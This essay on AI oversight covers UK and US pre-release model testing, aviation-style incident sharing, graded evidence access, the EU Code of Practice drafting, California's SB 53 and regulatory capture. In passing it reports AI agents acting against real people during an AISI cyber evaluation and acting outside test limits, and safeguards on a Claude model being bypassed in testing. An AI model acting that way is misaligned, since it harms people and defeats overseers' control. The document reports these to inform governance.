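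Forecasts matter because a law can take years to pass and will apply to models that don't exist yet. On 29 November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter that companies were using AI to build their next models. The institute thought this was speeding up development but called how far it would go "highly uncertain". Burnham read out parts of the letter at a parliamentary hearing, and *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the transcript. Companies' plans for automating their own research would help officials forecast progress more than another test of a current model would. Officials should also ask for old forecasts to see how accurate they were.

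### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain set up the institute in 2023 as part of its technology department. Leading companies have voluntarily let it test models before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way and attracting skilled staff despite paying less than companies do. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies.

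Companies have acted on some of the institute's findings. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had strengthened its safeguards against biological misuse in response to more than a dozen reports of weaknesses from the institute. OpenAI might have found some of these weaknesses itself later, but probably not all of them before the models' release.

The institute's effect on government decisions is harder to trace. The day after the institute sent its November letter, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI and proposed four international "guardrails". He told the hearing that the proposals came from the institute's advice and from conversations with other leaders and AI companies, but an outsider can't tell which of these mattered most.

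The institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, which may affect what the institute publishes. If testers find a serious weakness and report it privately, the company can fix it and will probably invite them back. If they publish it, the public learns about it, but the company may be less willing to share its next model. Staff could reasonably choose to report privately every time, even if no one threatened them, and the public would never hear about the worst results.

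There is no direct evidence that this has happened, and the institute's stated reasons for leaving results unpublished may be genuine. The institute has also published unflattering results, including a joint report with its US counterpart in November 2024 on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The report found that known methods could get around the safeguards they tested in most cases. A complete list of the institute's tests, with dates but no results, would at least let outsiders count how many tests had unpublished results.

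Private evaluators also depend on companies' consent. At the November hearing Liam Byrne, an MP, said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Byrne gave no details, and Burnham's answer did not address the redactions. They may have protected real secrets, but readers could judge this better if evaluators stated who asked for each redaction and, in general terms, why.

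### Losing access in September 2026

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. An official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1.

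*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request also covered models the two companies had launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5. The White House had reversed its position by 11 October (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). By then those models had been public for nearly three weeks, so it was too late to test them before release.

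Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two news reports. They argued in November that the institute's operating model had been under threat and that the institute could no longer assume it would have privileged access. They want it to do more work that depends less on early access, such as researching verification and supporting British companies that check AI systems.

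This would keep the institute useful if it lost access again, but officials would still lack the evidence. Private testing firms can't easily supply it, because even a certified firm can't test a model that the developer won't share. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) also found that independent third-party firms made up a fairly small part of Britain's AI assurance market of over 524 companies.

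Parliament could require developers to give the institute access before they sell a frontier model in Britain. The institute would then depend less on companies' goodwill, and could publish results they dislike with less risk of losing access. It would still depend on the US government, because an American company can't break a US export order to comply with British law, and might delay its British release instead. So Britain would also need an agreement with the United States that set a limit of perhaps a week on how long US agencies could have a model before the institute gets it.

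Burnham's guardrails don't go this far. They call for developers to be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and for independent experts to be able to check how developers manage those risks. But *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) asks companies to be transparent and offers them the institute's help. At the hearing, Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside the laboratories. They could then see internal models and abandoned tests, but without a law the company could ask them to leave.

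### The American framework

The voluntary US framework for access to models up to 30 days before release began with a June 2026 executive order that disclaimed any licensing requirement. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, considered the order a good structure for regulation but criticised it for not making the framework compulsory. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objected that the order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency must publish a draft and respond to comments.

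The government could already compel companies through export controls. In June, it used them to freeze two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, with a directive about their foreign use (Hendrix, 2026, *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*). OpenAI later limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

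In July CNBC reported that the administration had also begun deciding who could use new models early, a choice OpenAI and Anthropic had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

The administration finalised the framework in August but did not publish it. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had asked to see it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law on public access to government records. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the nonprofit's complaint that the executive branch was choosing which companies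 could release products and which customers could use them, without oversight from Congress or the public.

The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. It sent only an index of what it was withholding, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises:

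- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security
- 28 messages to AI companies, totalling 46 pages, that identified "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before release.

The government argued that disclosure could gravely damage national security. It also cited confidential business information and the privacy of presidential discussions, and claimed it could not reasonably separate out any part for release. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these arguments as of 6 November.

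The government has a good reason to keep the names of the trusted partners secret, because publishing them would show spies where they could steal a powerful hacking model. The basic rules seem less likely to help an attacker, so the government could publish which kinds of model the framework covers, who makes the decisions and what happens when a company refuses to take part.

| What civil society might want to know | Britain | United States |
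|---|---|---|
| Which models the government tested before release | Some, from the institute and companies | Only what companies or journalists disclose |
| How it tests them | In part; the institute's main testing software, Inspect, is open to anyone | Not public for the framework |
| What it found | Selected results and general trends | Not public for the framework, though CAISI has published tests of some Chinese models |
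| Whether companies fixed the problems | Often unknown | Unknown |
| The terms of access | Voluntary, with many details private | Withheld |

British civil society can criticise AISI's methods and check some of its findings. For example, AISI found that two recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Anyone with enough computing power can rerun tests on an open model. American groups, by contrast, have had to spend their effort trying to get the framework's text. The US government has much more power over developers, but outsiders can't tell whether it uses that power to reduce danger, reward friendly companies or both.

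### How airlines share safety data

American aviation is the strongest example of competitors sharing safety data with a regulator. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team began work in 1998, after a White House commission called for an 80 per cent cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and industry jointly lead it. Its members include airlines, aircraft and engine makers, NASA, and unions of pilots and air traffic controllers, but no passenger groups.

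The system works in four steps:

1. Pilots and other airline staff report their own mistakes. At each participating airline, a committee from the company, the FAA and usually the union reviews the reports. The FAA doesn't punish honest mistakes reported this way, but crimes and deliberate violations get no protection.
2. Airlines send these reports, along with data from flight recorders, to a programme that the nonprofit MITRE runs for the FAA. MITRE removes the identities of airlines and crews before sharing its findings, and the FAA has agreed not to use the data for punishment. An airline can compare its own record with the industry average without seeing any competitor's.
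3. Teams of experts work out why accidents or near misses happened and propose fixes. They score each fix on how much risk it would have removed in past accidents and how practical it is.
4. Members agree on which fixes to adopt and carry them out, mostly voluntarily. Another team tracks whether they have done so and whether the danger has declined.

The team claims that the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83 per cent from 1998 to 2008. Other factors could explain part of this. The mid-1990s were unusually deadly, so some improvement was likely anyway, and aircraft were getting safer in other countries too. The FAA also required airliners to carry an important safety device, which warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. The team had promoted this device, so it shares the credit with the regulator.

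The pooled data probably contributed little to the 83 per cent, because MITRE's programme began only in 2007. For most of that decade, the team worked mainly from investigations of past accidents. The figure is therefore better evidence for analysing accidents together and tracking the fixes than for sharing data. The team's work probably accounts for a good part of the result, but nobody has compared it with what would have happened without the team.

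Sharing data also does little if nobody acts on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found in existing records that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near the airport 15,214 times since October 2021.

AI companies have some of the same reasons to cooperate as airlines. A crash at one airline frightens passengers at all of them, and a disaster at one AI company would probably bring new rules for the whole industry. But AI companies also compete on the abilities that make their models dangerous, so a rival may learn how capable a company's next model is from a detailed report of what an agent did. A company may also benefit when a competitor has to delay a release.

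Safety is also easier to measure in aviation than in AI, because everyone agrees on what a crash is and the FAA knows how many flights there are. AI developers have no settled definition of an incident, and only they know how often people use their systems. A body could start with a narrow, easily recognised category, such as AI agents that act outside the limits of a test. The institute reported one such case of its own in August 2026 and described it as one of several in the sector.

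Removing names hides the source of a report less well with four or five companies than with dozens of airlines. If a report described an agent breaking into a model-sharing platform, readers would know which company it came from. An AI body would have to combine reports by type and delay publishing some of them. Members will still often guess the source, so the body should also forbid them to use the reports against a competitor.

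Voluntary cooperation in aviation also has a strong regulator behind it. The FAA can ground an airline and make a fix compulsory, while a separate agency investigates accidents and publishes what it finds. The UK institute has no such powers, so companies might report to it more freely than to a regulator. This is partly why NASA, rather than the FAA, has collected confidential reports from pilots since 1976. But another agency would need the power to act when companies ignored what the reports revealed.

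### A graded access scheme

A government could divide the evidence about each model into three levels, so that it can show evidence to civil society without publishing everything.

| Level | Who sees it | What it contains | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Everyone | Which model officials tested, for how long and for which dangers; the main results; whether the company fixed serious problems | The day of release, or 30 days later if a fix is still under way |
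| Confidential report | Government staff and vetted experts from civil society and universities | Methods, full results, failed tests, incident reports, forecasts and the company's response | At least ten working days before the body gives advice; public after a year unless an official renews the restriction with reasons |
| Secret annex | Officials with security clearance, and at least two cleared experts with no industry ties | Working attack methods, biological details and weaknesses in a company's own security | A yearly review of whether each part still needs to be secret |

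California already has a simple version of this for incidents. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but the office must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027. The law has no equivalent of the middle level for civil society.

In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. An auditor needs at least the middle level of access, because a summary written by the company or the government is one of the things the auditor has to check.

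Civil society organisations should nominate the experts, and an office outside the testing agency should vet them for skill, conflicts of interest and ability to keep secrets. If companies could veto experts, they would probably remove the most effective critics. Experts the office rejects should get written reasons and a right of appeal.

Experts at the middle level would sign a confidentiality agreement, and its terms matter as much as the access. A badly written agreement could silence someone who was free to speak before joining. It should therefore:

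- cover specified facts, never the expert's opinion of the company or the body
- leave out anything the expert already knew or learns elsewhere
- let the expert state publicly whether the summary is accurate, incomplete or misleading
- let companies ask for redactions, but leave the decision to an official, who publishes the number and types of redactions
- allow the expert to report wrongdoing to a regulator or legislator.

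An expert from a consumer group can't tell colleagues what is in a confidential report, so the group can't easily judge whether its expert is doing a good job. The third term solves this problem with a public verdict, which the group can ask about and which gives the government a reason to write an honest summary.

The scheme still fails if a company never discloses a bad result. Often only the company's staff know it exists, so whistleblowers are the main check on whether the company has disclosed everything. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped these terms after journalists reported them.

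SB 53 bans retaliation against employees who report catastrophic risks, and requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. But its main protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. A better law would cover all employees, contractors and outside evaluators. It would also protect reports of serious danger even when the company had broken no law, since few laws cover frontier AI. Whoever receives a report should have to reply by a fixed date. The law shouldn't protect anyone who publishes a working attack method when a confidential report would have been enough.

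### The security objection

Every additional person with access might leak something, and a leaked test result could help an attacker. Small nonprofits usually have weaker computer security than large companies, and foreign intelligence services would quickly learn which experts had clearance. Testing can also cause harm. The UK's AISI acknowledges in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that AI agents used their internet access to act against real people during one of its cyber evaluations. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and reconsidered their design.

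This is a strong argument for keeping some material secret and letting defenders fix their systems first, but a weaker one for excluding civil society, because many other people already have access. The US government withheld the names of its trusted partners, saying they came from AI companies' confidential customer lists. Some customers can therefore use a powerful model before its release, while independent critics can't read the rules for who gets it.

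Letting a few more people read a secret report adds little risk of a leak if they are as careful as the existing readers. Suppose 200 people can see the report and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 18.1 per cent. Adding five vetted experts raises it to about 18.5 per cent.

If the experts were ten times as likely to leak, the total would rise to about 22 per cent, which is a more serious risk. The body can reduce it by having the experts read documents on government computers in a secure room, so that no copy reaches a nonprofit's office. It can also split up the most dangerous material. For instance, an expert judging whether a company has fixed a flaw needs to know how often an attack succeeded before and after the fix, but usually doesn't need the instructions for the attack.

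## Drafting rules together and recording disagreement

Members of a collaborative body can read the same test report and still disagree about whether companies should have to hire outside testers, but someone has to write the rule. Anyone can follow this process in unusual detail for the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI by comparing its three drafts with the final text.

### What the code is for

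The AI Act places binding duties on every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU. Developers of the most advanced models have extra duties because these models may pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk large enough to affect the whole EU market. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations belongs to this group. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The act gives little detail on how to do this, and the code fills it in.

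Companies must comply with the act whether or not they sign the code, which is voluntary. The European Commission treats the code as a simple way to show compliance. A company that refuses to sign has to show it by other means.

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, first had to judge whether the code was adequate. Throughout the negotiations, the Commission had the power to write common rules itself if the code was inadequate or late. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) point out in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission could also adopt the code, perhaps in a stricter version, without the companies' signatures.

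### Thirteen drafters and a thousand participants

The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 experts to chair four working groups and write the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. It chose them partly for their independence, including a lack of financial interests. The groups covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance inside companies. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting on 30 September 2024 (European Commission, *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2024). A timeline by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) gives the dates of the drafts.

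| Text | Published | Time for written comments | Responses to the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 14 days | 354 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 27 days, including Christmas | 336 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 19 days | Not in the draft's own count |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | None | None |

The drafters had three weeks between the first deadline for comments and the second draft, so they would have had to deal with about 17 responses a day while rewriting the text. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says that where a passage hadn't changed, the drafters may not have got to it yet. A group whose suggestion was missing therefore couldn't tell whether the drafters had rejected it or hadn't considered it.

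### How three provisions changed

| | Risks every company must assess | Outside evaluation before release |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Six, including large-scale discrimination | "Sufficient" testing by independent experts |
| Second draft | Five, still including discrimination | Required in defined cases; the company may rely on its own tests if it can't find a qualified assessor |
| Third draft | Four; discrimination becomes optional | Required unless the model is "sufficiently safe" |
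| Final code | Four | Required unless the model is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe, or reasonable efforts to find an evaluator fail |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The second draft moved automated research under loss of human oversight and kept discrimination on the list.

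Google and Microsoft then asked for the assessment of discrimination risks to become optional. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl obtained confidential papers that the two companies had sent to member states, and found that both had made the request in identical words. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* concludes that the companies got what they asked for in the third draft.

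The identical wording is good evidence that the companies coordinated, but weaker evidence that they caused the change, because the drafters also had a legal reason for it. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) describes that reason as a narrow reading of the AI Act, under which a systemic risk must result from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Discrimination fails this test because much weaker models can also discriminate. The second draft had already listed the link to advanced capabilities as a criterion, so the drafters might have removed discrimination without any lobbying. CDT objected that the act gives discrimination as an example of the risks these models pose.

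Corporate Europe Observatory also criticises the second draft for creating a weaker category of "additional risks", such as invasions of privacy. But the second draft was slightly stricter on these risks than the first, because it committed companies to considering them, whereas the first said only that companies "may" identify them.

The final code names four risks that need particular attention: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the code's wider account of systemic risk also includes risks to fundamental rights. Discrimination can therefore still count as a systemic risk, but a company has more room to decide that it doesn't.

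The record on outside evaluation is much better, because the second draft has boxes explaining the changes. Developers said that there were too few qualified evaluators, that outside assessment could be unnecessary and onerous, and that it might become a system of official approval. Other participants wanted compulsory testing before release, and some wanted stricter rules than those in the first draft. The drafters responded with a flowchart showing when a company needed an outside assessor.

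Neither side clearly won. The third draft made outside assessment the default, and the final code restored the exemption for companies that can't find an evaluator. The final code is also more specific about access. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), evaluators should get adequate access, which can include the model's internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, nevertheless warn that the discretion the EU's approach leaves to developers could weaken the limits on AI agents. Under the exemption for comparably safe models, for example, the developer is the first to judge whether its model qualifies.

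A smaller change affected when officials see the evidence. The first draft asked companies to send the AI Office a safety report before they released a model. Developers worried that this implied they needed approval, so the second draft made the report due by the time of release and only encouraged companies to send it two weeks earlier. The developers had a fair legal point, because the act doesn't require approval. But officials who receive a report on release day can't act on it until the public is already using the model.

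### The complaint about privileged access

Developers had separate workshops with the chairs, as well as the working group meetings open to all participants. About half of the companies on the reported invitation list were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported in April 2025 that other participants had far less opportunity to argue their case. In the large online meetings, they submitted questions beforehand and voted on them. Officials normally considered the top ten, but insiders said controversial questions were sometimes sidestepped. Participants couldn't write comments during the meeting or speak without permission. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to a participant from the rights group Article 19, officials said only minor changes were still possible.

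The two organisations campaign against corporate lobbying, and some of their sources are anonymous. But the Commission announced the separate workshops itself, and in *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) it promised that all participants would receive minutes. Sources told the campaigners that the minutes never arrived. Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered developers.

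A group's influence depends less on its size than on what its members can do. A thousand people who can only vote on questions may have less influence than thirty who can explain a problem to the drafters and answer their follow-up questions.

There is a good case for giving developers some extra time, because they have to carry out the code and know which tests are practical and what each would cost. They may also speak more openly in a smaller meeting. The Commission justified the workshops by saying that the code was addressed mainly to developers. It held them under the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear without identifying the speaker.

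None of this explains why others shouldn't see the minutes. If a company tells the drafters that a test would take six months, an outside engineer who reads the minutes can say it takes six weeks. The engineer can't do that if the meeting is private and has no minutes. For the later code on labelling AI-generated content, the European Commission published minutes and a list of participants, so it evidently could have done the same here.

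The campaigners also objected to the consultants who supported the AI Office. One, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award, and another, the Centre for European Policy Studies, had several large technology companies as paying members. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that the campaigners were taking a complaint about conflicts of interest to the European Ombudsman. A professor of public management told them that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict. But the ties matter because the consultants' reported tasks included reviewing or summarising written comments, and whoever summarises hundreds of comments can decide which arguments the drafters notice. Conflict-of-interest rules should cover this work as well as the drafting.

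### Signatures as a bargaining tool

The Commission wanted major developers to sign the code, and the developers knew it. Meta announced in February 2025 that it wouldn't sign, months before the text was final. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory, "If they don't sign the Code, it's going to be a joke". The only threat civil society groups could make was to leave, and Reporters Without Borders did leave. Others stayed because they feared the code would be weaker without them.

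Nemitz, a former senior Commission official, and Oueslati, who works on AI policy at a nonprofit, wrote in June 2025 that a few leading American companies had been getting private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. If so, the last stage of drafting was the least open, even though changes made then were the hardest for others to contest.

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported the first signatures on 1 August, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 full signatories, including Anthropic. It does not list Meta or the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show compliance on transparency and copyright in another way.

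Companies had to meet their duties under the act from 2 August 2025, but the AI Office promised not to penalise signatories that were still putting the code into practice during the first year. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For signatories, the Commission concentrates on checking whether they follow the code, so the code's exemptions and definitions matter more than they did before enforcement began. Four months of enforcement is too little time to judge whether the code has made models safer.

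The signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. Its rules of procedure and membership are public. But agreeing on what "comparably safe" means could change the code as much as another draft would, and the civil society groups that helped write the code are not signatories. The taskforce should publish its interpretations and let outsiders comment on them before companies rely on them.

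### California's expert working group

California reached a law by a different route. On 29 September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it focused on the largest and most expensive models instead of how people would use them. He also asked three experts to recommend something better: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

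They and a mostly academic team published a draft in March 2025, invited comments for about three weeks, and released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June. Companies and civil society could comment, but the experts controlled the text. They didn't support or oppose any particular bill. Two of them, Rishi Bommasani and Anka Reuel, were also vice-chairs for the EU code.

Academic drafters can have interests and opinions too. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 and ran an AI company, World Labs, whose investors included Andreessen Horowitz, a prominent opponent of the bill. Avoiding drafters with a financial interest in AI would have meant choosing someone else. None of this shows that the recommendations were biased, and they supported several duties that opponents of SB 1047 disliked.

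In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, expanded a narrower bill, SB 53, and cited the working group's recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September, a year after vetoing SB 1047. Comparing the report only with SB 53 exaggerates the report's influence, because SB 1047 already contained many of the same ideas.

| The report's recommendation | In SB 1047 | In SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
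| Companies disclose their safety practices | Publish a safety protocol | Large developers publish a safety framework; all frontier developers publish a report with each new model |
| Companies report harmful incidents | Within 72 hours | Normally within 15 days |
| Outside experts assess risks, with legal protection for researchers | Compulsory yearly audits | Large developers say how far they used outside evaluators; no compulsory audit |
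| Whistleblowers get protection | Yes | Yes, though the bill included this before the draft report appeared |
| Thresholds don't rely on computing power alone | Computing power and training cost | Computing power, plus revenue above $500 million for the strictest duties |

The disclosure duties are the easiest to trace to the report, because Wiener added them soon after its release and cited it. He added incident reporting in the same expansion. The whistleblower protections can't have come from the report, although it may have helped keep them in the bill.

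Legislators can weaken a recommendation after the experts finish, as they did with outside assessment. The July version of SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement before the final vote. The law also left out SB 1047's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

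The working group probably contributed most by giving a governor who had vetoed one bill a politically respectable reason to sign another. Other events may have mattered as much, including a year of progress in AI and the US Senate's vote in July 2025 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. California might have passed a similar law without the group, or no law at all.

California's procedure took about as long as the EU's, a little under nine months from the veto to the final report. Its drafters didn't need companies' signatures, so no company could threaten to refuse to sign. But the drafters had no say in what the legislature did with their report. The EU's drafters wrote the text that companies now follow, which gave companies more reason to try to influence them.

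### What happened when US agencies sought consensus

American agencies have tried negotiated rulemaking, which seeks the agreement that the EU's and California's drafters did not need from their participants. An agency convenes a committee of representatives of the interests a rule will affect, usually with a neutral facilitator, to try to agree on a text before the agency proposes it. Under a 1990 law, consensus means that nobody on the committee dissents, unless the members choose another definition. The agency still publishes the proposal for comment and makes the final decision.

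Supporters expected this to save time and prevent lawsuits, because they thought people would rarely sue over a rule they had helped to write. Cary Coglianese, a legal scholar, tested both claims in *Assessing Consensus* (1997), mainly with rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

| EPA rules | Average time to finish | Share that ended up in court |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated | 2.8 years | 6 of 12 (50%) |
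| Comparison group of ordinary rules | 3 years | 26% |

Coglianese concluded that negotiation had not saved appreciable time or reduced litigation. Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation increased litigation. If every rule had a 26 per cent chance of a lawsuit, six or more of the twelve would still end up in court about 6 per cent of the time.

In *Assessing the Assessors* (2000), Philip Harter, a lawyer who had helped develop negotiated rulemaking, disputed Coglianese's method. He argued that Coglianese had counted cases where negotiation had failed or where the agency had delayed for other reasons. Harter calculated that successful negotiations took about a third less time than ordinary rulemaking. He also thought a simple count of lawsuits was misleading, because some suits were minor or concerned points outside the agreement.

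Coglianese answered that Harter was selecting the successes. For an agency choosing a procedure, Coglianese has the better argument about time, because the agency can't know in advance which negotiations will fail. Harter's point about lawsuits is stronger, since a quick settlement over one clause is much less of a burden than a fight over a whole rule. The way agencies choose which rules to negotiate also skews both comparisons. Negotiation looks better than it is if they choose easy rules, and worse if they choose bitterly disputed ones.

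Langbein's smaller comparison also found no drop in lawsuits, so avoiding lawsuits is a weak reason for an AI body to insist on consensus.

Consensus can also make the text worse. In later work Coglianese warned that negotiators tend to choose questions they can settle over more important ones, and to use vague words that each side can read in its own way. An AI committee that disagrees about how many outside tests a model needs might agree on "appropriate testing", but the dispute would return when the rule was applied to the first model.

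Reaching an agreement doesn't stop later lobbying either. In 1991 an EPA committee agreed on the outlines of a rule for cleaner petrol. Ethanol producers later sought better terms from the White House, and the EPA added a requirement that favoured ethanol. Oil companies sued, and in 1995 a court struck the requirement down.

### Working rules for a joint text

Someone who doesn't gain from the wording should write the first draft. Government staff can do this, or independent experts, as in the EU. Drafters should publish their financial interests and any public position they have taken on the proposal, because an expert with no money at stake may still be committed to one answer. Two lead drafters with different views would be safer than one. The final safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists its drafters by name,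 so readers at least know whom to hold responsible.

At each stage of drafting, civil society and academics should together get as much meeting time with the drafters as companies do. The body should publish minutes within a week and send any new text to all members at once. If a company needs a closed session to discuss a trade secret or a security weakness, the vetted experts who have access to confidential reports should attend, and the minutes should state the subject and who was present.

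Each new draft needs a list of the important changes and the reasons for them. The EU's explanation boxes were a good start, but they mostly referred to "providers" or "stakeholders" without naming them. A fuller entry for the discrimination change might have looked like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Large-scale, illegal discrimination moves from the required list to the optional one |
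| Who asked for it | Google and Microsoft, in papers sent to member states |
| Drafters' reason | The risk doesn't depend on the capabilities of the most advanced models |
| Main objection | The AI Act itself mentions discrimination as a risk of these models |
| What would reverse the change | Evidence that more capable models cause kinds of discrimination that weaker ones don't |

This works only if officials pass on what lobbyists send them. The Google and Microsoft papers went to governments, so the drafters may never have seen them. Every official involved should have to forward any written proposals they receive about the text to the body's secretary, who would publish them after removing real secrets.

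Members should decide disputed clauses by majority vote, because requiring unanimity gives every member a veto. Unanimous agreement also becomes less likely as a committee grows, even if nobody is deliberately obstructive. If each of 12 members has an independent 10 per cent chance of rejecting a clause, all 12 will accept it only 28 per cent of the time. Majority voting is safe only if companies don't hold most of the seats, and members with a direct conflict of interest should still leave before the vote.

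Anyone who loses a vote should be able to publish a signed dissent of a page or two alongside the text. The dissent should identify the disputed clause, propose different wording and give the evidence for it. Similarly, the nine members of the Bank of England's interest rate committee decide by majority, and the bank publishes how each of them voted. Early discussions can stay anonymous so that people can change their minds without embarrassment, but each person's final vote should be public.

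A company can quote a published dissent to argue that the science is unsettled, and a minister may find it easier to ignore a divided body. But a minister who hears only about the agreement may think that everyone supports a weak clause. A dissent is also useful when the majority is wrong, because the government then has the alternative wording.

The government should have to answer each recommendation and each dissent in writing. In the United States, the transportation secretary already has to answer recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. The secretary has 90 days to say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of a recommendation, and must give reasons for any refusal. An AI body might need answers within 30 days, or within a few days if a danger is urgent.

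Love's study of agencies that cite comments without changing their rules suggests that a written answer can still be empty. The answer should therefore state which evidence the government accepted, what it will change and by when. If the deadline passes without an answer, the responsible minister should have to publicly explain the delay to a legislative committee.

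## Checking results, testing for capture and ending the body

A government's written answers record what it did with each recommendation, but not whether its decisions got better or whether companies steered them. Carpenter and Moss consider it a basic error to settle either question by asking who gained, because almost any rule benefits someone. People often do this, and critics call the body captured if companies like a rule.

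### What counts as proof

Carpenter and Moss expect anyone who alleges regulatory capture to do three things:

1. State what the public interest requires, in terms specific enough that someone could show the account to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry intended this and did something effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

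"The public needs safe AI" fails the first requirement because no evidence could count against it. A claim that meets the requirement is "Outsiders should test every frontier model for its ability to help with biological weapons, because companies' own tests miss serious problems." That claim would look much weaker if outside testers examined 20 models and found nothing the companies had missed.

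An American case from 1927 shows why the other two requirements matter. The Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasting, which protected existing stations from competition, and scholars long treated the decision as a classic example of capture. Moss and Carpenter summarise a study by Moss and Decker that found essentially no evidence of capture. Listeners and manufacturers had also supported the decision, because it kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts, so the stations did not need to pressure the commission.

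Very few accusations of capture meet the full standard. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once decided which airlines could enter the American market, probably comes closest. Even there, they find it hard to prove that the airlines' own efforts caused the policy.

A standard this strict suits a public accusation but is too strict for deciding whether to reform a body. Companies do much of their lobbying in private, so a government could wait years for proof of intent. If policy has moved away from a clearly stated public interest, officials have reason to change who writes the drafts or attends the meetings, even without that proof.

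### Repair or abolish

Whether to repair or abolish a captured regulation depends on whether it still does some net good (weak capture) or not (strong capture). Moss and Carpenter compare the loss that capture causes (C) with the regulation's benefits (B) minus its costs (K). If any net benefit is enough to justify the regulation, capture is strong when C is greater than B − K.

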